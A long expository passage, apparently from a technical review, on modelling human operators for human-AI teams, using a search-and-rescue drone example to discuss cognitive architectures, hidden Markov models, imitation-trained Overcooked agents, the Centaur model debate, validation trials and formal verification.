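Stevens and colleagues used the model to plot workload over the course of a trial. The predicted workload peaked during the visual search and the decision, while the hard version of the listening task added the longest stretch of extra load. They concluded that help with listening would reduce total workload the most, and help with the search and the decision would lower the peaks. An autonomous manager needs this kind of information, but no one in the experiment had a task taken away.

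The same researchers had tested reallocation in simulation, with much simpler models than ACT-R. Fisher, Frame and Stevens, in *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems*, had a manager divide the four subtasks between two simulated workers and reconsider after every ten trials. In one model, a worker's accuracy depends on the number of subtasks, w:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁w))

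With β₀ at 2.5 and β₁ at −0.5, a worker is right 88% of the time with one subtask, 82% with two, 73% with three and 62% with four. A manager that has estimated β₀ and β₁ for each worker can calculate the effect of any reallocation before making it.

Fisher and colleagues paired each of five kinds of worker with each of five managers and ran each combination 500 times. Managers did best when their model matched the workers, but those with more complex models did poorly when the workers did not fit the models' assumptions. A manager that assumed each worker had a constant accuracy on each subtask did moderately well even when the assumption was false. With workers who tired and recovered, every manager did about as well as random allocation. None of the managers had a model of fatigue, because the researchers could not estimate its parameters reliably with the software they had. A designer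 who does not know how the drone operators respond to workload should probably start by assuming constant accuracy.

### A cognitive model as the machine's theory of its teammate

In *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, Leslie Blaha argues for putting the cognitive model inside the machine. To anticipate a person's actions, the machine needs to represent the beliefs, goals and mental processes behind them; if it only recognises patterns in the actions, it can only react. A cognitive model already represents these beliefs, goals and processes in a form that software can run.

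A drone team built on this proposal would simulate its operator as she worked, giving the simulation the same messages she received. If the simulation failed to recall the battery rule, the drones would remind her of it. If she acted in a way the simulation did not predict, the system would revise the simulation.

Blaha takes four requirements from research on the brain mechanisms behind human theory of mind. The model should be able to simulate a person's thinking, remain separate from the machine's model of itself and the task, allow for several people's perspectives at once, and develop its concepts through experience. Cognitive models can meet all four in principle, but Blaha presents no experiment and leaves open whether a full architecture is necessary and when a full theory of mind might disadvantage a team. The level-2 agent in the burning building was a small version of the idea,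 and it gave real people no detectable advantage.

### Hidden states and task flows

A hidden Markov model represents the operator as moving between a few hidden states, each of which makes some events in the log more likely than others. It does not require an account of memory or vision. It estimates the operator's state as the POMDP models of trust do, but it does not choose the machine's actions.

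Suppose the operator is either checking the drones' labels or accepting them without looking. She responds in under four seconds 20% of the time when she is checking and 90% of the time when she isn't. Between one label and the next, she has a 5% chance of stopping if she is checking and a 10% chance of starting again if she isn't. If the model begins with a 90% probability that she is checking, one quick response lowers it to 67%, a second to 31% and a third to 11%. A slow response to the fourth label raises it to 66%.

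An algorithm can estimate these probabilities from logs in which nobody has marked the states, but the analyst still has to choose the number of states and decide what they mean. A state called "not checking" might really be "looking at easy images", in which quick responses are harmless. The basic model also assumes unrealistic durations. With a 5% chance of stopping at each label, a spell of checking lasts 20 labels on average, but the most probable length is a single label. A semi-Markov version lets the analyst specify more realistic durations. If the designer adds a button to request a close-up, either version needs new logs, because the old ones contain no information about who would press it.

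Abstract task-flow models describe the whole team in less detail. *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams* (Langley and MacLellan, 2025) represents each member as a token that moves through a task sequence taken from a cognitive task analysis. It uses an extension of Petri nets, diagrams in which a step can begin only when the tokens it needs have arrived. For the drones, "review the image" would need both an image and a free operator. If three images arrive together and each takes her 17.65 seconds to judge and accept, the last one waits about 35 seconds.

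Langley and MacLellan illustrate the method with a cooperative game called Dice Adventure, and show how a simulation can predict how long a team will take and how likely it is to succeed. This lets a designer compare many team arrangements before building the AI teammate or running experiments with people. But somebody has to supply a time and a probability of success for each step, and these may be guesses if the machine does not yet exist.

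### Copying people in a simulated kitchen

A designer can also train software to reproduce what people did, without first explaining why they did it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it as often as possible before time runs out.

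The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They used a method called behaviour cloning, training a small neural network to predict a player's next move from features such as the position of the nearest onion. The network then served as a practice partner for an agent that learned by trial and error. They compared this agent with others that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

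Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without a human model usually kept moving round in one direction and collided with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could either lead or follow the person.

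The human model was crude. It sometimes got stuck, so Carroll and colleagues made it move at random after three steps in the same place. It played badly in two kitchens, which may explain why the agent trained with it did less well there. Its habits were also fixed, whereas real players learned to work around their partner. An agent that planned every move from the copied model did worse still, and it got caught in loops when they tested it with a model copied from a different set of games.

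They thought it unlikely that the agent had benefited from practising with a less predictable partner rather than a human-like one, but could not rule it out. Later work suggests that varied practice can help a good deal. In a test with 25 people in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with a range of conventions scored slightly higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than the average for people paired with an expert human.

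Training a machine with varied partners helps only if some of them want what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many efficient partners and then met a cook who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the cook's plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Similarly, drones trained only with operators who want to search as fast as possible could disregard an operator who is trying to keep drone noise away from a listening crew.

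### Centaur and the limits of prediction

The kitchen model learned from a few dozen players doing one task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur combines Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, with a small set of additional parameters trained on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text.

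Binz and colleagues held back data from 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did better than the unmodified Llama on experiments missing from Centaur's training data, including one on logical reasoning. Its uncertainty about each choice helped predict how long people took to respond.

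These tests mostly had Centaur predict a person's next choice from their previous ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a poor model can do well at this. Suppose an operator accepts 50 labels, learns that the classifier has started failing, and checks the next 50 images herself. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last action correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if it has to simulate an operator without her real choices to copy, it keeps accepting labels and never switches to checking images.

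Namazova and colleagues therefore ran Centaur through whole experiments. In one, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly to the new better option, and some simulated participants never switched. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur was not trained on, people have to notice that a sorting rule has changed. Centaur made far more errors than people did, and a specialised model predicted and imitated people better.

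The two groups also disagree about the horizon task. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent. The task was designed to show that people explore more when they have more choices left, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. A model can match people's average score without reproducing the effect, but the findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

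Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it contains no stated mechanism of thought, does not specify how long any mental process takes, and cannot learn after training. They also say that Centaur could probably be trained to reproduce any regular data, including patterns no human would show, while a theory like ACT-R rules some patterns out. Several of these critics have worked on ACT-R, so they have a stake in the argument, but their point about mechanism matters to designers. If Centaur predicts that an operator will accept a wrong label, the prediction does not show whether she needs more time or a clearer picture. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes to a task or give it absurd instructions.

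*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, September 2026) gives a partial answer. The team included three of Centaur's creators and one of the researchers who had criticised Centaur's simulations. They used Centaur in place of human participants while other AI software proposed and revised theories of how people choose between two products, then tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions differed from the observed share of choices by about 14 percentage points on a typical pair of products, compared with about 33 for a classic theory in which people decide using the most reliable cue that separates the options. Theories that the same software had developed from the ten human experiments were off by about 13 points.

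Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur diverges from people in places, but argue that it only needs to be accurate about the differences between competing theories, and that the final judgment should rest on human data. Their task also avoided some of Centaur's known weaknesses, because it resembled experiments in the training data, gave participants no feedback, and made each choice independent of the last. Supervising drones has none of these advantages. The operator learns from results, each decision affects the next, and much of the evidence is in pictures.

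### Choosing a family

| Family | What it can explain | Data and labour | What happens on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Which step of perceiving, recalling or acting causes a delay or an error | Few data to begin with, but much expert work to write the rules | It has no rules for the task until someone writes them |
| Hidden Markov model | When the operator changes her way of working | Long logs, plus a decision about the number and meaning of the states | Its probabilities may no longer hold, and new events need new logs |
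| Abstract task-flow model | How waiting, handovers and team size affect time and success | A task analysis and an estimate for each step | The designer can quickly redraw it, but the estimates may be guesses |
| Model learned from behaviour | Very little without further analysis | Many recorded choices and little theory | It still makes predictions, and may give no sign that they are wrong |

The evidence for these families comes mostly from laboratories, games and simulations. Stevens and colleagues had eight people do simulated intelligence work, and the kitchen players came from an online marketplace. Centaur has by far the most data, but they come from psychology experiments in which participants lose a few points for a mistake. GOMS predicted the productivity of telephone operators doing their normal jobs, but it covered timing rather than judgement. A designer can borrow a model's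 structure from laboratory research, but should expect to re-estimate its parameters with working operators.

### Fitting one operator from a few observations

Binz and colleagues note that Psych-101 mostly lacks information about individual differences, among other things. A drone team needs this information because it has to work with one particular operator, and there are few observations of her on her first day.

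A group prior makes up for this by treating what earlier operators did as a starting estimate. Suppose operators in training accepted wrong "no survivor" labels 30% of the time on average, and that the differences between them make this average worth ten observations of a new person. The estimate for her is

(10 × 0.30 + wrong labels accepted) / (10 + wrong labels shown)

If she accepts 4 of the first 6 wrong labels, her own rate is 67%, but the estimate is only 44%, because a run of 6 could easily be bad luck. If she goes on to accept 40 out of 60, the estimate rises to 61%, and the group has little influence on it.

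The weight of ten corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between operators. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the group would have a weight of about 83 observations, and the first 6 labels would move the estimate only from 30% to 32%. A group prior therefore adjusts slowly to an unusual operator when the earlier operators were all alike, as they may well have been if the designer recruited them from one training course.

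The method works for any parameter, including how fast a person's memory decays or how noisy their choices are, but a short session is enough to estimate only a few. The designer can leave the rest at the group's average. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead learning several models from different people and using whichever best fits the new partner. A drone system might have one model of a cautious operator and one of a hasty operator, and a few minutes of clicks could be enough to choose between them.

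Physiological signals can provide evidence when the operator isn't clicking. Rauffet (2021, *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*) combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, and uses the result to trigger assistance. In a hidden Markov model, a heart-rate reading is another observation that changes the probability of each state, just as a quick or slow response does.

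Resting heart rate varies widely between people, so the system needs a baseline for each operator. It also should not count heart rate and breathing as independent evidence, because climbing stairs would raise both. An eye tracker is more useful than either for telling whether the operator is checking images, because it can show that she accepted a label without looking at the image.

### Noticing that the operator or the machine has changed

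A model fitted to an operator in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The simplest precaution is to give older observations less weight. If each new label reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, an observation loses half its influence after about 34 labels. Reducing the weights faster would let the model adapt sooner to changes in the operator, but a few unusual responses would also shift the estimate more.

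The system can also test directly for a change. Suppose it occasionally shows the operator a past mission image that shows a survivor but is labeled "no survivor", and discards her answer before a crew can be sent. The model predicts that she will accept 30% of these wrong labels, and the designer wants an alarm if the rate rises to 60%. A cumulative sum test keeps a running score. Each acceptance adds ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and each correction subtracts ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, but the score never falls below zero. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 3, five acceptances in a row will trigger it.

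With one test image every five minutes, those five acceptances take at least 20 minutes. More frequent test images would give an earlier warning but take up more of the operator's time. A lower threshold would also give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms. The designer can estimate how many by simulating operators who have not changed.

The alarm does not identify the cause. Fatigue should build up with time on task and ease after a break, so the system can compare her results before and after one. In the simulations by Fisher and colleagues, a tiring worker's accuracy changes at each step in proportion to

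β₁ × workload + β₂

where β₁ is negative and β₂ represents recovery. With β₁ at −0.001 and β₂ at 0.0015, the worker recovers with one subtask and declines with two or more. Two such workers who share four subtasks equally will both decline. A manager that knew this could give one of them three subtasks while the other recovers, and then swap. Stevens and colleagues also propose using projections of fatigue to move tasks before performance falls, but they have not yet tested this.

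Learning can look like carelessness in a log, because an operator who has learned to recognise rolled carpets will respond faster, as she would if she had stopped looking carefully. Her accuracy on the test images distinguishes the two, since it rises with learning and falls with carelessness.

If the machine has changed, several operators' behaviour is likely to change at about the same time. The system can detect a classifier update from the software's version number, without having to infer it from operators' behaviour. It should then keep its estimate of how well each operator spots survivors without the classifier, but reset its estimate of how much she relies on the classifier to the group average, because she formed her habits with a classifier that made different mistakes.

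## Testing the model and the team before use

Before the drones fly with a model of their operator, their designer needs to know whether the model predicts people it was not fitted to, whether the team finds more survivors because the drones use it, and whether anyone can show that the design stays safe in situations nobody has simulated. A model might predict every click and still not change what the drones do. Even if the team does well in every trial, it might fail in a mixture of dust, low batteries and fatigue that no trial included.

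### Predicting people who were not in the data

If a designer fits a model to 70% of each operator's responses and predicts the other 30%, the model already reflects the habits of every operator it is tested on. A fairer test sets aside all the responses from some operators, and a harder one also sets aside a whole condition, such as every mission flown after a classifier update. The harder test is closer to the designer's real problem of predicting how people will use a system that doesn't exist yet.

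The model also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. For wrong "no survivor" labels, the baseline could predict that every new operator accepts them at the average rate of earlier operators. If an elaborate model can't predict acceptance more accurately than that, its extra structure isn't helping. It is also a bad sign if a model needs new parameter values for every condition, because nobody will have those values for an untried design.

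The number of operators in the test usually matters more than the number of labels each one sees. Suppose again that operators accept 30% of wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and that each judges 50 wrong labels. With three operators, the measured average has a standard error of about 9 points, so a perfect model could easily appear wrong by that much. Showing each operator 500 wrong labels would only reduce the error to about 8 points, while testing 20 operators with 50 each would reduce it to about 3.

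### Five models of the same pilots

In a six-year project, NASA had five teams model the same airline pilots' tasks with different tools. *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety* (Leiden and Best, 2005) compares the results. One task was taxiing to the gate at Chicago O'Hare in poor visibility, where crews in a simulator had made 12 major navigation errors in 54 trials. The other was an approach to Santa Barbara, with and without a new synthetic vision display that shows the terrain ahead even in cloud.

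The table shows how each team explained wrong turns on the ground and how much of the variation in pilots' visual attention during the approach its model accounted for.

| Tool | Main causes of wrong turns in the model | Variance in attention explained |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R (Rice and Illinois) | Too little time to use an accurate strategy | 68–93% on new flight segments |
| ACT-R variant (Micro Analysis & Design and Carnegie Mellon) | Forgetting or confusing the instructions | 69–86% for individual pilots |
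| Air MIDAS | Interrupted tasks, lost memories, or false assumptions about what others know | 31–77% |
| D-OMAR | Habit or expectation, when the other pilot is too busy to prompt | No statistic |
| A-SA | Poor awareness of the situation | 36–64% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because the teams used different measures, scenarios and parts of the flight. Some models also drew more on the data than others. The Air MIDAS team took its pilots' routine scanning pattern from the eye-tracking records, so its results for attention largely reproduced an input. A-SA did better, at 70–86%, on richer data from another experiment.

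The Rice and Illinois team's test was closest to the standard procedure that Leiden and Best describe, in which modellers adjust a model to one condition and then predict another. After adjustment, the model explained 98% of the variance in one segment flown with the new display. It then explained 85% and 93% in two segments with traditional displays, but only 68% in another segment with the new display. Its predictions of how pilots' eyes moved between displays explained as little as 42%, so the 98% would have been a poor guide to how well the model predicted other data.

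Only three pilots supplied the eye-tracking data, and Leiden and Best warn that all three might have been above or below average. Late in the approach, the pilots spent 19%, 34% and 49% of their time looking at the synthetic vision display. D-OMAR predicted 28%, which is fairly close to the average of 34%, but the pilots differed so much that a prediction of 40% would have looked just as good.

The taxiing models used five accounts of the pilot's mind, and all five could produce wrong turns, so producing a wrong turn is weak evidence for any one account. The modellers also had to arrange for errors to happen. In D-OMAR, for example, they kept the second pilot busy when he should have prompted the first. Leiden and Best explain that aviation procedures catch most ordinary mistakes, so a modeller has to set up the unusual circumstances in which one gets through. Modellers usually have only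 a crude estimate of how often those circumstances occur. Such a model can help a designer discover how an error might happen, but the error rate it predicts depends on that estimate.

In *Issues and Challenges in Human Performance Modeling in Aviation* (Byrne, Allard and colleagues, 2008), the NASA organisers conclude that validation was especially difficult for systems still at the concept stage. The synthetic vision work suggests two reasons. Pilots had little training with the display, so their habits may not have settled, and the modelling teams disagreed about how pilots would use it. Under the plan for the display, pilots were not meant to use it to command the aircraft. The Air MIDAS team assumed that pilots would respect this, while other teams let their simulated pilots act on the speed and altitude the display showed.

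Leiden and Best consider human models better at relative predictions than absolute ones. If a model predicts that one person will miss more survivors with six drones than with four, a designer can therefore trust that comparison more than the predicted number of missed survivors.

### Finding out whether the model helps the team

A trial of the whole team should compare it with several alternatives, either by randomly assigning each operator to one arrangement or by having each operator try them all in a random order.

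| Alternative to the full system | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The operator alone | Whether the drones' software helps at all |
| The drones alone | Whether the operator still adds anything |
| Both, with no model of the operator | Whether adapting to her helps |
| Both, with a simple fixed rule | Whether adapting well requires a model |
| Both, with estimates copied from another operator's session | Whether the estimates have to be about her |

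The comparison with the drones alone is easy to leave out, but it matters because the human-AI combinations in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. The last comparison, in which the drones adapt to somebody else's trust and workload, is unusual but easy to run. If the team does equally well in that condition, the benefit comes from varying the display, and the machine doesn't need to estimate the operator's trust or workload.

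Counting missed survivors may not be enough to show which arrangement is better. Suppose one arrangement misses 10% of survivors and another misses 11.2%, which correspond to the 50 and 56 people in the earlier calculations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 10,000 images with survivors for each arrangement. If one image in 20 has a survivor, each arrangement would need more than 200,000 images in total. The designer can make the trial smaller by using a higher share of images with survivors or by giving every arrangement the same images, but will still need to measure how the team works as well as its results.

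Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, make a similar case to military testers. They argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its members, and that mission outcomes alone don't reveal a team's vulnerabilities. They group measures into capability (what the team could do at the start), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what results). For the drones, these might include whether the operator and the software have compatible maps, how quickly work moves to whoever is free, and how many survivors the team finds. They do not report a trial of this framework.

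### High scores with little teamwork

A team's score may not show how much its members depend on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), measured this dependence between cooks in the kitchen game Overcooked. It describes each action by the conditions the action requires and creates. Two actions are interdependent when one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action requires, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The handover is constructive if the onion contributes to the final goal and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

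One study tested four agents from research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) in a cooking game with two kitchens. In one kitchen, neither player could make soup alone. In the other, each player could make it alone, but passing onions across a counter could save time. The agents played with a scripted partner, with copies of themselves, with a model of human players learned from data, and with people. The study recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot.

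| Agent | Score with the human model, cooperation optional | Score with people, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers with people, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers with people, cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

When cooperation was optional, the correlation between score and constructive handovers with human partners was only 0.19. People often put something down for the agent to use, but the agents failed to take up 70–98% of these offers. When cooperation was required, the correlation was 0.81, and the agents failed to take up 37–41% of offers.

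Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only when the task requires it. But the correlation is high partly because nobody can serve soup in that kitchen without handovers. In the other kitchen, two cooks who make few handovers may still work well together by keeping out of each other's way. The method also counts putting an onion on the counter as an offer, even if the player only wanted to free their hands.

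The results with the scripted partner are easier to interpret because this partner didn't make up for the agent's failures by cooking alone, so they showed in the score. It only put onions on the counter and left the rest to the agent. HSP and FCP ignored every offer, and their teams scored nothing. COLE's team managed 0.6 constructive handovers on average, compared with 4.4 if both players had followed the strategy. A test of the drones should therefore include operators, or scripted stand-ins, who do not redo the drones' work.

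Test partners also need to differ in their aims. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, an agent spoiled a cook's tomato soup. The same agent would have passed a test in which every partner wanted onion soup.

The table shows another problem, which Biswas and colleagues do not discuss. In the optional kitchen, HSP scored highest with the human model but third with people, while COLE tied for last with the model and came first with people. Although the model could play the game well enough, it was not good enough for choosing between the agents, since a designer who tested them with simulated partners would have chosen HSP.

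In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added 0.3 times a measure of constructive handovers to the training reward for three agents. Handovers increased during training and scores stayed about the same. The researchers did not report testing the retrained agents with people, who might find extra handovers a nuisance. For the drones, such a measure would be safer to use for diagnosis than for training. A log could show what share of the operator's requests for a second look the drones acted on, and how often she repeated a search that a drone had already done.

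### Simulation and proof

These trials cover only the cases that someone ran. If a designer simulates 3,000 missions without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the simulated missions resemble the real ones. Wang and Pinto cite an estimate that a self-driving car would have to cover billions of miles before its safety record alone inspired confidence.

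Formal verification proves that a property holds in every situation a mathematical model allows. One main method is model checking, in which software starts from the initial state, adds every state that can follow it, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, it lists the events that led there. For the drones, a forbidden state might be "the operator has marked a block as searched, but no drone has photographed all of it". The software would find the case where drone 4 returns unnoticed, even if no one had thought of it. The other main method is theorem proving, in which an analyst guides software through a proof, as in the analysis of Air France 447 with Coq.

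The guarantee covers only what is in the model, and the model has to be small. A drone with five modes and ten battery levels has 50 possible states, so six drones together have about 15.6 billion. Including the operator's possible states multiplies that number again. Simulation can include much more detail because it doesn't have to visit every state.

Simulation and model checking can work together. Wang and Pinto describe research by Houser and colleagues in which an air traffic simulation produced one sequence of events, and a model checker searched the possibilities around it for conflicts. The simulator then reproduced any problem the model checker found in more detail. A drone designer could do the same with the ten busiest minutes of a simulated mission.

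### Time, probability and belief

A safety requirement for drone 4 might read: "Five minutes after the drone leaves, the probability that the operator still believes it is searching is below 1%." Verifying this requires a model that handles time, probability and belief. Few of the formal models in Wang and Pinto's comparison combine all three.

| What the formal model describes | Time | Probability | Belief |
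|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's tasks | No | No | No |
| Tasks with possible errors | In one of two entries | In the same entry | No |
| The operator's thinking | Yes | No | No |
| Information passing among several operators | No | No | Yes |
| Mode confusion | No | No | No |
| Workload | Yes | No | No |
| The operator's beliefs | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means researchers demonstrated the ability on a real property, so a language that can express time only in principle does not count. Of the 12 entries behind this table, five handle time, three handle belief and one handles probability, but none handles both time and belief. The logic that gives pilots degrees of belief does not count as probabilistic because it contains no probabilities of events.

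Most of the survey's simulation models handle time and many handle chance, but none handcan represent belief, so in 2023 no model in either of the survey's tables could handle the requirement for drone 4. A designer could split the requirement, using a logic of belief to find situations in which the operator might be wrong and a simulation to estimate how long those situations last. The combined result would fall short of a proof because the link between the two parts would be unproven.

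Wang and Pinto recommend describing what an operator can do instead of the mental processes behind it, and building the analysis from parts that would each have a contract. For example, if the operator has no more than two open alerts, she acknowledges a new one within 20 seconds, and if she does that, the drone never leaves a block without her knowledge. An analyst could check each contract separately, without enumerating all 15.6 billion states. But workload makes people hard to divide up this way, because an analyst who knows the workload of two separate tasks usually has to collect new ratings to find the workload of doing them together.

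They also call for languages that combine knowledge, time and probability, though they acknowledge that verification in such a language may become intractable. Their last recommendation is that the tools explain their results in terms that human factors specialists and experienced operators can check. These people may not be able to build a formal model or read its results, but they are the most likely to notice a false assumption about the operator.

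### From a simulated driver to a safe controller

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to get the benefits of a detailed simulation and a proof together. HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as a car that shares control with its driver. Their framework has four steps:

1. Simulate the person in a cognitive architecture.
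2. Learn a small state machine that behaves like the simulation.
3. Treat the automation and everything it can't control as opponents in a game, and compute a strategy that keeps the system safe.
4. Run that strategy with the full simulation, and refine the state machine if it fails.

In their case study, a simulated driver follows another car along a single lane. The driver is an ACT-R model that watches the time headway, h, which is the number of seconds the car would take to cover the gap ahead at its present speed, and adjusts its acceleration by

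Δa = k₁Δh + k₂(h − h*)Δt

where h* is the headway the driver wants. The first term responds to a gap that is opening or closing, and the second moves the car back towards the desired gap.

To learn the state machine, software feeds sequences of headway readings, sorted into four levels, to the simulated driver and records the accelerations and the mental steps behind them. The same reading can produce different responses, depending on what came before. In one part of the published record, a reading of level 1 leads to no acceleration after an earlier 1, but to strong braking after an earlier 2. The software merges histories into a single state if they lead to the same responses in every continuation it tries. It then compares the state machine with the simulation on random sequences and corrects the state machine whenever they differ. The final state machine had 13 states and 52 transitions,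 one for each headway level in each state.

The automation has three modes. It normally accepts the driver's acceleration, gives a hint when the risk rises, and brakes when the risk becomes critical. To solve a game like this, software first removes the collision states. It then removes any state from which the driver or the surroundings can force the system into a removed state, whatever the automation does, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. If the starting state remains, the automation has a winning strategy. If not, the designer can give the automation more powers, such as stronger braking, or learn a more detailed model of the driver.

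The model checker UPPAAL found a winning strategy for the car. Hajnorouzi and colleagues present part of a simulated drive in which the automation gives the driver a hint when risk is moderate and overrides the driver when they accelerate towards the car ahead. They report that the strategy kept the cars apart and avoided unnecessary interventions.

The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "all admissible human behaviours" suggests. The learned state machine is deterministic, so it allows only one response to each history, whereas a real driver might brake one day and hesitate the next. The car in front also follows a fixed pattern of movement. The main property proved is that the following car never gets ahead of the car in front before the destination, which does not by itself require a safe gap. In two of the sample drive's three rows of normal driving, the applied acceleration differs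 from the driver's choice, although the automation should not have changed it. This may only reflect when the software recorded each value, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not apply the refinement loop, so the study does not show whether it would converge or how many rounds it would need. They added the timing by hand, based on ACT-R's standard cycle. Methods of this kind generally assume that the automation can observe the person's mental state, which a real car could only estimate from signs such as gaze direction. They have not yet tested the state machine or the strategy with real drivers.

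For the drones, the simulated operator's inputs could be messages and her outputs could be "acknowledges" or "carries on". The game would show whether announcing each return is enough to prevent a block from being wrongly marked as searched. If it isn't, the designer could have the software prevent that mark until the photographs cover the block. That rule would work for any operator, so the proof would no longer depend on the human model. Where no such rule exists, the proof is only as reliable as the state machine's match to the simulation and the simulation's match to real operators. The match to real operators has to be tested on new people, as with any other model.

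### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators must decide how much of this evidence can replace experience. In the panel that Byrne and colleagues published in 2008, Terry Allard of the US Federal Aviation Administration asked whether human models had matured enough to help transform air traffic control. He wanted researchers to validate the models on current operations before applying them to new ones, and expected applying them to new operations to be the hardest part.

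Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots now pose the same problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two of them. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. The research, published in 2025, could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flight with present cockpits would be as safe as flight with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of one pilot's check on the other. Single-pilot flight would have to overcome the same hazards with no second pilot on board to wake for help.

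The available models address only part of this. Wang and Pinto found few attempts to predict performance in a single-pilot cockpit, and those they describe mostly count tasks or estimate workload. An earlier simulator study with helicopter test pilots found that flying alone increased workload despite advances in the cockpit. A workload model can show that one pilot has time for every task, but not how many of that pilot's mistakes a second pilot would have caught.

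EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the machine helps a person achieve their goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the machine pursue a shared goal, maintain shared awareness of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work. A drone that only labels images would be cooperating. Six drones that replan the search around what their operator is doing would be closer to collaboration, so their designer would also need evidence that the operator's understanding of where each drone is and what it has searched matches the software's.
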